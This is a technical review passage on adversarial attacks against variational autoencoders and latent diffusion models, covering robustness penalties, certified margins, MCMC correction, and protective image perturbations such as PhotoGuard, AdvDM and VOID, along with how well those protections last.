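The total correlation is zero if the coordinates are independent. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, it equals −½ log(1 − ρ²), or about 0.83 when ρ = 0.9. The β-TCVAE subtracts (β − 1) times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective. Because this penalty applies to the codes as a group, it interferes less with the information each code gives the decoder about its own picture. When Willetts and colleagues trained both models on CelebA with β = 10, the noise in the β-VAE's codes levelled off, while the β-TCVAE's codes became noisier still. The β-TCVAE's overall quality also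 fell less as β rose.

Researchers developed both penalties to get "disentangled" codes, in which each number controls one recognisable feature, such as hair colour. Willetts and colleagues found that the gain in robustness generally does not come from better disentanglement, so the noise and smoothness are more likely causes.

### Tests of the total-correlation penalty

Willetts and colleagues first ran targeted latent attacks on β-TCVAEs trained on three sets of simple images: geometric shapes, chairs and computer-generated faces. They recorded the final value of the attack's objective, which combines the remaining distance from the target code with the distortion of the picture, so a high value means a poor attack. On all three datasets the value rose as β increased from 1, but in many cases it fell again once β became too large. The length of the code had little effect on the value.

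Willetts and colleagues then tried the total-correlation penalty on hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes and usually reconstruct pictures better. In the simplest kind, the layers form a chain and the decoder receives only the bottom one. The penalty did not make these models more robust, and they suggest this is because an attacker only needs to control the bottom layer. Their Seatbelt-VAE therefore passes every layer to the decoder and applies the penalty to the top layer. A latent attack on this model has to match the target's codes in all the layers at once.

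They compared the models under three attacks:

- a latent attack that uses the KL divergence between code distributions
- a latent attack that uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which for these Gaussians depends on the plain differences between means and between standard deviations
- an output attack

Each model was tested against 500 attacks of each of three types, using 10 pairs of images and 50 weights on distortion in the attack's objective. Models with the total-correlation penalty resisted all three types better than standard VAEs, and four-layer Seatbelt-VAEs did better than single-layer β-TCVAEs.

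At the largest β on the chairs and faces, the KL attack's objective against the Seatbelt-VAE grew by a factor of about ten million. This figure overstates the gain in robustness. The divergence divides by the variance of the target's code, so a single coordinate with very little noise can make it enormous, and in a four-layer model the attack sums four divergences. The negative log-likelihood of the target picture under the attacked code, a second measure, only doubled.

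Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the codes and then attacked the VAE, using a picture with a different label as the target. The table shows the results for a small fully connected classifier.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 57% | 16% |
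| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

The Seatbelt-VAE did best under attack on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. This robustness came with a drop of 9 percentage points in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but no drop on SVHN. As the penalty weight β rose, the quality of its reconstructions fell more slowly than the β-TCVAE's, and at β = 20 they still showed facial details that the β-TCVAE lost.

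Later tests of the single-layer models were less favourable. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak trained β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs with β = 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust of each. They used untargeted latent attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and measured the similarity between clean and attacked reconstructions, with 1 meaning identical. On MNIST, the similarity was 0.36 for an ordinary VAE, 0.50 for the β-VAE and 0.46 for the β-TCVAE. On Fashion-MNIST, both penalties reduced the similarity slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 and 0.42 respectively.

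Regularisation reduced reconstruction quality. The β-TCVAE's squared error was 43% higher than the ordinary VAE's on MNIST and 20% higher on Fashion-MNIST. The penalties also did not protect a classifier from an attacker who targeted it directly. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy was 8% with an ordinary VAE, 11% with the β-VAE and 5% with the β-TCVAE. In the tests by Willetts and colleagues, the attacker had only tried to imitate another picture's code, which is an indirect way to fool a classifier.

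A total-correlation penalty makes it harder to steer a VAE towards a chosen image, but the evidence that it stops an attacker from ruining the output is mixed. Kuzina and colleagues did not test the Seatbelt-VAE, which had the strongest original results.

### A margin around each picture

All of these tests share the weakness that a better attack might succeed where the ones tried did not. Camuto and colleagues instead looked for a region around each picture within which no attack can reliably succeed. They take the reconstruction of the clean picture's mean code as the reference, so that their r-robustness criterion for a perturbation δ becomes

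$$\Pr\Big(\big\|\mathrm{dec}(\mu(x+\delta) + \sigma(x)\odot\xi) - \mathrm{dec}(\mu(x))\big\|_2 \le r\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where the probability is over the noise ξ. The margin R(x) is the largest size for which the VAE is r-robust to every smaller perturbation. This version lets the perturbation change the mean code but not the standard deviations, a simplification that rests on their finding that most of the damage comes through the means.

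To bound the margin, let p be the probability that the clean picture's own reconstruction falls within r of the reference. This must be above ½ to begin with. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The possible codes for the picture form a Gaussian cloud around the mean code. An attack shifts the whole cloud, and it succeeds once at least half of the codes decode to something further than r from the reference.
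2. For an attacker, the best possible decoder would separate good codes from bad ones by a flat boundary, at right angles to the coordinate in which the cloud is narrowest.
3. If σ_min is the smallest standard deviation, this boundary lies at a distance σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud. Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A shift of that length puts the centre on the boundary and makes half the codes bad. With any other decoder, the attacker needs at least as long a shift.
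4. For a small perturbation, the shift is about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the mean code. Its length is at most ‖J‖_F ‖δ‖, where ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J.

Putting these together gives

$$R(x) \ge \frac{\sigma_{\min}(x)\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J(x)\|_F}$$

up to terms that vanish for small perturbations. With σ_min = 0.1, p = 0.9 and ‖J‖_F = 0.5, the margin is at least 0.256. For networks built from straight-line pieces, such as those with the common ReLU activation, the approximation in step 4 is exact as long as the perturbation stays within one piece.

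Camuto and colleagues compared the bound with margins estimated by running maximum-damage attacks on 25 images and five networks per dataset. The estimated margins rose almost linearly with the bound, and images with larger margins suffered less damage. However, the estimates depend on the attack, so a stronger attack could lower them. Camuto and colleagues also found that larger values of β increased the margin across MNIST, as the formula predicts when the codes are noisier and the Jacobian is smaller. Penalising the Jacobian directly was less practical, because it made the VAE a worse generator.

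### A guarantee chosen before training

The margin above must be computed after training, separately for each picture. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues derived a margin that applies to every picture and can be chosen before training. They limit the Lipschitz constants of the decoder and the encoder mean to a and b respectively, and fix the vector of standard deviations σ. They also replace the probability of ½ with a level q, a number unrelated to the encoder distribution q(z|x).

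The decoder can stretch the distance between two codes by at most a factor of a. If one code comes from the clean picture and the other from the perturbed one, their expected squared distance is at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖². Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{the reconstructions differ by more than } r\big) \le \frac{a^2\left(b^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2\right)}{r^2}$$

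Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 1 − q and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the guarantee:

$$R \ge \frac{\sqrt{(1-q)\left(r/a\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}}{b}$$

When r = 5, q = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, setting a = b = 2 makes the expression under the root 0.5 × 6.25 − 0.04 = 3.085, and the margin is at least 0.88. With a = b = 4, the margin is at least 0.215, so doubling both constants divides the guarantee by about four. The noise matters much less. Removing it in the second case would raise the guarantee only from 0.215 to 0.221. The full theorem also contains a second bound, based on the tail of a chi-squared distribution, and the guarantee is the larger of the two.

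Barrett and colleagues enforce the limits by splitting the allowed Lipschitz constant evenly between the layers. For example, in a three-layer network with a constant of 8, each layer may stretch distances by at most a factor of 2. They keep each weight matrix close to orthonormal, so that it does not stretch distances, and then multiply its output by the permitted factor. They use GroupSort as the activation, which sorts the values within small groups and cannot increase distances either.

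On MNIST, all of these Lipschitz-constrained VAEs had larger average margins under maximum-damage attacks than a standard VAE. As the constants shrank, the margins grew but reconstruction quality fell. Constants between about 5 and 10 were useful in practice, since smaller ones degraded reconstructions too much and larger ones left the models no more robust than standard VAEs. The constrained encoders also spread their codes far more widely than the prior, so random draws from the prior rarely landed near a real code. Giving the KL term more weight corrected this.

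At these useful settings, the guarantee covers only very small perturbations. Barrett and colleagues tested with r = 8, q = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, for which the formula gives a margin of about 0.22 when both constants are 5 and about 0.05 when both are 10. By comparison, changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.44. The threshold for counting an output as unchanged is also lenient, since a distance of 8 spread over 784 pixels is about 0.29 per pixel. The margins measured with attacks were always larger than the guaranteed ones, often much larger. Barrett and colleagues accept this gap because the guarantee holds for every picture and every attack within the margin.

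### Whether noise helps or hurts

Noise affects the first bound in two ways. The factor σ_min multiplies the margin, which alone would favour more noise, but the probability p also depends on the noise, because noisier codes scatter the reconstructions more widely even without an attack. The first bound therefore does not necessarily conflict with the second, in which the noise term reduces the margin.

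A decoder that simply multiplies a one-number code by a makes this easy to calculate. The reconstruction stays within r when the noise is no larger than r/a. If r/a = 1, the top of the first bound changes with the noise as follows:

| σ | p | Φ⁻¹(p) | σ × Φ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 9.93 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | below 0 | no margin |

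With this decoder, more noise always lowers the first bound too. More noise can raise the bound only if p stays high, which requires a decoder that becomes smoother as the noise increases. For instance, doubling σ and halving *a* would leave p unchanged and double the margin.

Adding noise during training can make a VAE more robust, because a decoder trained on noisy codes has to learn to tolerate them. Camuto and colleagues trained MNIST models with 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 added to every standard deviation, and the estimated margin rose with the amount added. Barrett and colleagues instead fix the decoder's smoothness in advance through the parameter *a*, so further noise can't make the decoder smoother and only makes its output less predictable. Noise added to a decoder after training likewise mostly blurs its output.

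Even in training, more regularisation eventually stops helping. The smallest r for which an unattacked VAE meets the criterion grows with both β and the added noise. If β is too large, the reconstructions vary so much that the model fails the criterion without being attacked.

### The most vulnerable direction

The Frobenius norm in the first bound adds up the encoder's sensitivity in all directions, but an attacker needs only one. If an encoder has 20 independent directions with a stretching factor of 1 each, the Frobenius norm is about 4.5, although no perturbation moves the mean code by more than its own length. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, look at the directions separately. They measure the size of a perturbation by how far it moves the code, using the matrix

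$$G(x) = J_\mu^{\top} J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top} J_\sigma$$

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the encoder's means and standard deviations. For a small perturbation, δᵀGδ is the expected squared distance that the code moves. Geometers call G a pullback metric, because it carries distances in latent space back to the space of pictures. Among perturbations of a given length, the most effective one points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue. Without J_σ, this is the direction that stretches the mean code most, which the simple approximate attack described earlier also uses. With G in hand, an attacker needs just one step and no search. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, such steps hardly changed the input but changed the reconstruction a great deal.

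Khan and Storkey use the largest eigenvalue as a robustness score, where lower is better. They trained β-VAEs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10, and the score improved as β rose. At higher β, an attacker also needed a larger step to do the same damage. However, their formula for the attack multiplies the step by the eigenvalue. If the experiments used this formula, models with a low β received larger perturbations at the same nominal step, which would exaggerate the difference.

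Their second score is an entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ λ log λ. They read a high value as a sign that some directions are much more vulnerable than others, which is doubtful because, for eigenvalues that add up to 1, entropy is highest when all of them are equal. For example, two eigenvalues of 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. If the eigenvalues are not scaled to add up to 1, the score also mixes up their size with their spread. For both reasons, the largest eigenvalue is a safer guide than this score.

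As an alternative to a high β, Khan and Storkey propose mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures. For a blend of 30% of one picture and 70% of another, training penalises the encoder if its code differs from the same blend of the two pictures' codes, and the decoder if it doesn't turn that blended code back into the blended picture. This fills some of the gaps between codes, where the decoder's output would otherwise be unconstrained. Mixup lowered the largest eigenvalue on both datasets. Khan and Storkey support their claim of better reconstructions only with sample pictures, not measurements, and they note that gaps may remain, especially with little training data. They also considered only untargeted attacks of limited ℓ2 size. A score based on derivatives at a single point guarantees nothing about larger perturbations, for which the network may behave quite differently.

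### Correcting the code after an attack

In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina and colleagues correct the code when the model receives a picture, without changing how the model is trained. They hypothesise that an attack moves the code into a region that is improbable given the picture. The decoder can help detect this. If an altered picture of a kitten still looks like a kitten but its code decodes to something else, the code is a poor fit for the picture.

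The defence starts from the encoder's code for the doctored picture x_a and moves it towards codes with a high value of

$$p(z|x_a) \propto p(x_a|z)\,p(z)$$

It does this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample from a distribution by taking many small random steps. The version used here, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the code a random push, moves it several steps using the gradient, then accepts or rejects the new position according to its probability. After many rounds, the decoder receives the final code.

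Kuzina and colleagues prove a bound on how far the corrected codes for the attacked picture x_a can differ from the encoder's normal codes for the clean picture. The first part of the bound comes from stopping the chain too early and shrinks with more rounds. The second comes from the difference between the two pictures and vanishes as the perturbation shrinks. The third is the encoder's error in approximating the ideal code distribution, which more rounds cannot remove.

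The results for ordinary VAEs are below. Similarity is between the clean and attacked reconstructions at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Accuracy is for a simple classifier that uses the codes, first without an attack and then with an attack budget of 0.1.

| Dataset | Defence | Similarity under attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0.36 | 90% | 8% |
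| MNIST | MCMC | 0.76 | 76% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 0.47 | 78% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MCMC | 0.54 | 56% | 14% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit) | none | 0.19 | 100% | 4% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit) | MCMC | 0.90 | 42% | 16% |

The defence worked very well for reconstructions on two of the three datasets. It also improved reconstructions of clean pictures, reducing the squared error on MNIST by 17%, and made NVAE more robust on MNIST and CelebA. It is much less attractive for classification. The classifier's accuracy on clean inputs fell by between 14 and 58 percentage points, although Kuzina and colleagues state that the defence does not reduce performance on such inputs. Accuracy probably fell because the classifier had been trained on the encoder's mean codes rather than on corrected ones.

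Kuzina and colleagues' comparison includes Smooth Encoders, an earlier method that attacks the encoder during training. One version kept 87% digit accuracy on coloured MNIST at a budget of 0.2, compared with 11% for the Monte Carlo defence. That version's reported reconstruction error was more than six times as high, although Kuzina and colleagues suspect a mistake in the original figures and have contacted that paper's authors. The Monte Carlo defence is also slow because every picture needs hundreds of extra rounds. They tried up to 1,000, and more rounds gave better protection.

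In these tests the attacker did not know about the defence. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because an attacker needs the decoder to account for the correction, and the decoder may be secret. In the scenario of Kos and colleagues, however, the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE, including the decoder. Kuzina and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the attack's objective included the Monte Carlo step, and found such attacks much harder to construct. Part of the difficulty may come from the randomness of the correction, which could hinder the search for an attack without making the model safer. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated adaptive attacks, designed around a particular defence, might do better.

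Ramanaik and colleagues later ran such a test with GRILL, which uses the gradients of earlier layers. They treated the autoencoder and the Monte Carlo correction as one system and searched for the perturbation that most changed its final output. For comparison, they adapted the strongest earlier attack on each model to the defence in the same way. Besides its large advantage on NVAE and β-VAE, mentioned earlier, GRILL changed the output by up to 35% more on TC-VAE and 15% more on DiffAE. The researchers attribute the larger gaps on β-VAE and TC-VAE to the defence itself, which acts on the code and so suppresses attacks that depend on the code's gradients. GRILL had no advantage on the masked autoencoder, where the correction was less effective anyway because that model's codes are not random.

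These percentages compare two attacks on a defended model. Even the adaptive attacks did less damage overall than attacks on undefended models, so the defence still helps. But the Monte Carlo correction protects less than tests with the earlier attacks suggest, and unlike the Lipschitz limits, it guarantees no margin for a given perturbation.

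## Attacks on latent diffusion models and direct changes to latent codes

A latent diffusion model contains an autoencoder, so a perturbation that misleads the encoder can spoil the pictures the whole model produces. Attackers usually do this to protect their own work. Artists may not want a model to imitate their style, and photographers may not want strangers to alter their portraits. Before publishing a picture, they can add a protective perturbation that viewers should barely notice but that should make the picture useless to anyone who feeds it into a diffusion model.

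### The route through an image editor

To edit a picture x according to a text prompt c, a latent diffusion model takes four steps:

1. The encoder turns the picture into a code, z₀ = enc(x).
2. The model mixes the code with Gaussian noise ξ to get a noisy code z_t. The number t sets the amount of noise.
3. A denoising network predicts the noise, and the model removes it little by little, using the prompt to steer the result.
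4. The decoder turns the final code into the edited picture.

The mixture in step 2 is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\xi$$

where ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. A large t therefore keeps little of the original picture and gives the prompt more influence.

The image owner controls only the pixels, so a protective perturbation can affect the rest of the model only through the encoder. It may move the latent code z₀ so far that the later steps start from the wrong picture, or it may change z₀ in a way that makes the denoising network predict the noise badly.

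The added noise also weakens the perturbation. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VOID* that the factor in front of z₀ in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is only about 0.2 at t = 700. A shift of 0.5 in one number of the code then shrinks to 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.98. However, the picture's own code shrinks by the same factor, so the noise hides the picture too.

Someone who wants to imitate a style rather than edit one picture can train on several examples. Textual inversion learns a new "word" that stands for the style or subject of a handful of pictures, while fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Both methods begin by encoding the pictures, so a perturbation enters through the encoder, as it does in editing.

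### Attacking the code or the noise prediction

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed a protection called PhotoGuard, which comes in two versions. The encoder version is a latent attack with a fixed budget:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\mathrm{enc}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2$$

The target can be the latent code of a plain grey picture. The second version, an output attack, optimizes a perturbation to make the final edited picture grey. Working backwards through all the denoising steps needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics processor had, so Salman and colleagues worked back through only a few of them.

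In one example, the editor received a photograph of two men watching tennis and the prompt "two men in a wedding". With the encoder version, the result had visible flaws but still showed two men in wedding suits, whereas with the output version the suits were gone.

Salman and colleagues compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of unprotected ones, using a budget of 16/255. Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features extracted by an image-recognition network. Identical sets score 0, so a higher score here means stronger protection. The encoder version scored 131 and the output version 168, compared with 83 for random noise of the same strength. FID tends to be high for small sets, which probably explains much of the random-noise score, since those edits looked almost the same as the unprotected ones. FID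 scores from different studies are not comparable, because each study uses its own reference pictures.

AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, targets the noise prediction. Its purpose is to stop models from imitating paintings. A diffusion model learns by reducing the error in its noise predictions, and AdvDM changes the picture to increase that error:

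$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\xi}\,\big\|\hat\xi(z_t, t) - \xi\big\|_2^2 \qquad \text{with } z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(x+\delta)$$

Here ξ̂ is the network's prediction. Averaging over every t and every draw of the noise would take too long, so each step of the search picks one t and one noise sample at random and moves every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the error. This is meant to make the model assign the picture a low probability and fail to learn from it. However, the training error only gives an upper bound on the negative log-probability, so a higher error does not guarantee a lower probability.

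The evidence for AdvDM is therefore mainly experimental. In one test, the researchers used textual inversion on 100 photographs of aeroplanes and generated 1,000 new pictures. Precision in the table is roughly the share of new pictures that resemble the originals.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| no perturbation | 54 | 0.66 |
| 2/255 | 54 | 0.30 |
| 4/255 | 117 | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 186 | 0.04 |
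| 16/255 | 217 | 0.02 |

At the smallest budget, precision fell by more than half while FID barely changed, so how effective a protection looks can depend on the measure. Liang and Wu (2023) then combined the two kinds of objective in *Mist* and found that the resulting perturbations worked against a wider range of imitation methods.

### Is the encoder the weak part?

AdvDM's objective targets the denoising network, but its perturbations reach that network through the encoder, so its success does not show which of the two fails. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argued from several kinds of evidence that the encoder is the one that fails.

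They first measured how much the code changed when AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist perturbed a picture. After putting pixels and codes on a common scale, they found that the largest change in the code could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. They also encoded and decoded protected pictures without running the denoising network. The decoded pictures showed the same blurs, colours and patterns as the spoiled edits.

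Finally, they bypassed the encoder and perturbed the latent code directly to increase the prediction error. Even with a perturbation budget nearly ten times the one they used for pixels, the network predicted the noise reasonably well in their examples.

A change that they made to save computation supports the same conclusion. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's objective is a product:

$$\nabla_x \,\|\hat\xi - \xi\|_2^2 \;\propto\; (\hat\xi - \xi)\,\cdot\,\frac{\partial \hat\xi}{\partial z_t}\,\cdot\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}$$

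The middle factor describes how the denoising network's output changes when its input changes. Xue and colleagues left it out, which halved memory use and cut the time per picture from about 65 to 30 seconds. The protection stayed about the same, with an FID of 257 instead of 254 at medium editing strength. If the attack worked by exploiting the denoising network, leaving out this factor should have weakened the attack.

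Reversing the objective, so that the perturbation made the noise predictions more accurate, also spoiled the edits by blurring them. The FID was lower, at 220, but people rated the protection at 4.34, compared with 2.03 for AdvDM and 1.16 for no protection. Since both raising and lowering the prediction error can ruin an edit, that error cannot fully explain the damage.

In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) compared latent diffusion models with diffusion models that add and remove noise directly in the pixels and so have no encoder. They attacked each model through its own prediction error and measured how much the attacks raised the FID of the edited images.

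| Model | Works on | Rise at 4/255 | Rise at 8/255 | Rise at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-256 | codes | 36 | 55 | 89 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | codes | 70 | 134 | 181 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | codes | 68 | 134 | 181 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 2 | −3 | 1 |

These models also differ in their training data, size and resolution, but none of these differences separates the two groups as clearly as the encoder does. Xue and Chen suggest that the pixel models are robust because training exposes them to Gaussian noise of every strength, so a small perturbation adds little new. At 16/255, however, a measure of structural similarity for Guided Diffusion's edits fell from 0.66 to 0.57, so some trace of the perturbation probably survived.

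Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, tested the encoder's role within a single model. They applied an existing attack on fine-tuning to the latent codes instead of the pixels, so the attack could no longer use the encoder's gradient. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the altered codes. These codes decoded into pictures with an odd style, and the fine-tuned model reproduced that style instead of failing.

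Yang and colleagues also attacked a pixel model and followed the perturbation through its layers. The difference between clean and attacked signals grew in the middle of the second half of the network, then shrank before the output. They think shortcut connections from earlier, less affected layers caused this. Both experiments were small, and Yang and colleagues illustrate the first with pictures instead of measurements. A perturbation budget in latent space has no exact equivalent in pixels, so "weaker" is hard to define. Still, the result agrees with the other two studies, which used different methods.

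*VOID* seems to contradict Xue and colleagues, who saw the codes change up to ten times as much as the picture. Qiu and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of five encoders, separately for the means and the standard deviations that each produces. For the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1, the constants were 0.67 for the means and 5.6 for the standard deviations. A constant of 0.67 implies that the means change less than the picture does.

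The two findings are compatible if *VOID*'s constants use the ℓ2 norm, since Xue and colleagues used ℓ∞. A 512 × 512 colour picture contains 786,432 numbers, and its code contains 16,384, 48 times fewer. If a change keeps the same ℓ2 size, the numbers in the code must change on average by √48 (about 6.9) times as much as those in the picture. With a constant of 0.67, this factor can still reach 4.6, and individual numbers can change by more. An encoder can therefore reduce a perturbation's ℓ2 size and still change individual numbers in the code enough to do damage.

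### Attacking the encoder's noise

*VOID* exploits the sensitivity of the encoder's standard deviations. The encoder's code is a random draw, μ + σ ⊙ ξ, and Stable Diffusion normally keeps σ small. If one number in the code has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, every draw is close to 1. If the standard deviation rises to 3, most draws fall between −5 and 7, so the mean has little effect on the result. PhotoGuard replaces one picture's code with another's, whereas *VOID* is meant to make the code mostly noise. In the small VAEs that Camuto and colleagues tested, by contrast, most of the damage came through the means.

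A second term acts on the prompt. In step 3, the denoising network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the difference between them steers the picture towards the prompt. *VOID* tries to flatten this difference. The full objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \lambda \sum_{j} \sigma_j(x+\delta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\xi}\Big[\mathrm{sd}\big(\hat\xi(z_t,t,c) - \hat\xi(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big)\Big]$$

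where ∅ means no prompt and sd is the standard deviation over the entries of the difference. The owner cannot know which prompt an imitator will use, so an automatic caption of the picture stands in for it. The method also changes only the half of the picture where people are least likely to notice.

Qiu and colleagues compared *VOID* with 24 other protections at a budget of 8/255. Averaged over five datasets and six imitation methods, *VOID* had an FID of 365, while the next best protection, Smooth, reached 113. When they tested the parts separately, the term for the encoder's noise accounted for nearly all of the effect. That term alone gave an FID of 366, and adding the prompt term lowered it to 350 but helped the perturbation transfer to other models. So the strongest protection in this comparison also works mainly through the encoder, but through an output that earlier methods had largely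 ignored.

The same weakness affects classifiers that rely on a latent diffusion model for defence. Qiu and colleagues tested two systems that use such a model to clean each picture before classifying it. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and an attack budget of 4/255. Under standard attacks, the systems kept an accuracy of 74% to 76%, close to the 78% they reached without an attack. With *VOID*'s objectives, accuracy fell to about 0.1%. The standard attacks had greatly overestimated the systems' robustness, as they had with the autoencoder defences.

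### How long the protection lasts

Protecting a picture is harder than carrying out an ordinary attack because the owner has to choose the perturbation once, before publishing, while an imitator can study the picture for years with better tools. Salman and colleagues warned from the start that cropping, filters or cleaning methods might remove PhotoGuard's effect, and that it might not work on future models.

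Xue and Chen found that cleaning pictures with a strong pixel-based diffusion model could remove existing protections. On their test pictures, edits of unprotected originals had an FID of 166. AdvDM raised this to 297, and cleaning brought it back down to 161. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model instead left the FID at 300, which is further evidence that the encoder is the weak part. A weaker pixel model removed most but not all of the effect of eight protections, leaving FIDs between 182 and 230. Xue and Chen also show examples in which cleaning defeated Glaze, a protection tool that many artists use.

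Yang and colleagues responded with AntiPure, a perturbation that targets the cleaning model. It distorts fine detail and makes the model less able to judge how much noise remains. In their tests, it left more distortion after cleaning than earlier protections did. But they concluded that attacks on a cleaning model can't cause the large structural damage seen in attacks on Stable Diffusion. AntiPure therefore aims to make imitations more expensive and easier to recognise as fakes, rather than to prevent them.

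*VOID* resisted removal better than competing protections. Qiu and colleagues tried eight countermeasures, from ordinary image processing to methods designed around how these protections work. For SDEdit, a common editing method, the most effective countermeasure reduced Smooth's FID from 121 to 8. For fine-tuning, ACE's FID fell from 220 to as low as 41. *VOID*'s FID fell no lower than 113 for SDEdit, from 299, and 163 for fine-tuning, from 417.

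They also ran an adaptive test in which the imitator retrained the whole model, including the encoder, on protected pictures. This took about two hours and 79 GB of memory. The FID was still 247, or 219 when the training specifically countered the inflated noise. The pictures remained badly blurred. On a different version of Stable Diffusion, the lowest FID was 176.

These are strong results for a protective perturbation, but they do not establish that *VOID* is safe to rely on. Its developers ran all of the tests, and a later attack can greatly change how effective a defence appears, as happened with the Monte Carlo defence for VAEs. FID also averages over many images, while an imitator can make many attempts and needs only one usable result. A face may remain recognisable even in a severely distorted picture. In the worst cases, the countermeasures removed more than half of *VOID*'s effect,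 although there has been little time to improve them.

Protection also depends on the imitator's model. Qiu and colleagues designed their perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the scores stayed near 300 or above on three related models but were 105 and 87 on the newer FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. Those two scores were still far better than those of Smooth and ACE. The edits had badly wrong colours and shapes but no longer collapsed into noise. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes this loss of effect on unfamiliar models as a persistent problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that earlier perturbations meant to transfer between models were ineffective against commercial editors whose internals are hidden.

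A larger budget can make a perturbation more likely to survive file compression, but it also makes the published picture noisier, as *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes. The noise is a drawback for artists, who want people to enjoy the picture.

Salman and colleagues proposed that the companies that build the models should help protect pictures. A company could offer a tool that adds protective perturbations to pictures and train its future models to respond to the same perturbations. Older protections would then keep working on that company's new models, but this would not help against models whose developers refuse to take part. With present methods, a protective perturbation can make imitation slower and less convenient, but it is a poor substitute for legal protection or for keeping a sensitive picture private.

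### Tampering with the code

If someone can change a code after the encoder has produced it, the encoder's robustness no longer matters. In the scenario of Kos and colleagues, the attacker could not touch the transmission. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, consider an attacker who can. One device encodes a picture and sends the code, and the attacker alters it slightly on the way to a second device, which decodes it. With z₀ as the original code, the attacker solves

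$$\max_{\|z - z_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \mathrm{dec}(z_0)\|_2^2$$

A targeted version instead brings the output close to a chosen image, such as an all-black one. Lu and Chen assume that the attacker can see the decoder's output for any latent code but need not know how the decoder works. However, their experiments use the decoder's gradient, so they test an attacker who knows more than they assume.

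The experiments covered attacks on three kinds of VAE, which differ in how training pulls the latent codes towards the prior. The codes had 10 numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion-MNIST and 128 for CelebA. The attack took 10 steps, with budgets of up to 1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and up to 2 on CelebA. On all three datasets, the images became steadily worse as the budget grew.

These budgets are substantial compared with the size of a typical code. A random draw of d numbers from a standard Gaussian prior lies about √d from the origin, which is 3.2 for 10 numbers and 11.3 for 128. The largest MNIST change was nearly a third of that distance, and the largest CelebA change was about a sixth. However, an attacker on a communication channel does not have to keep the changes invisible, because nobody looks at the code.

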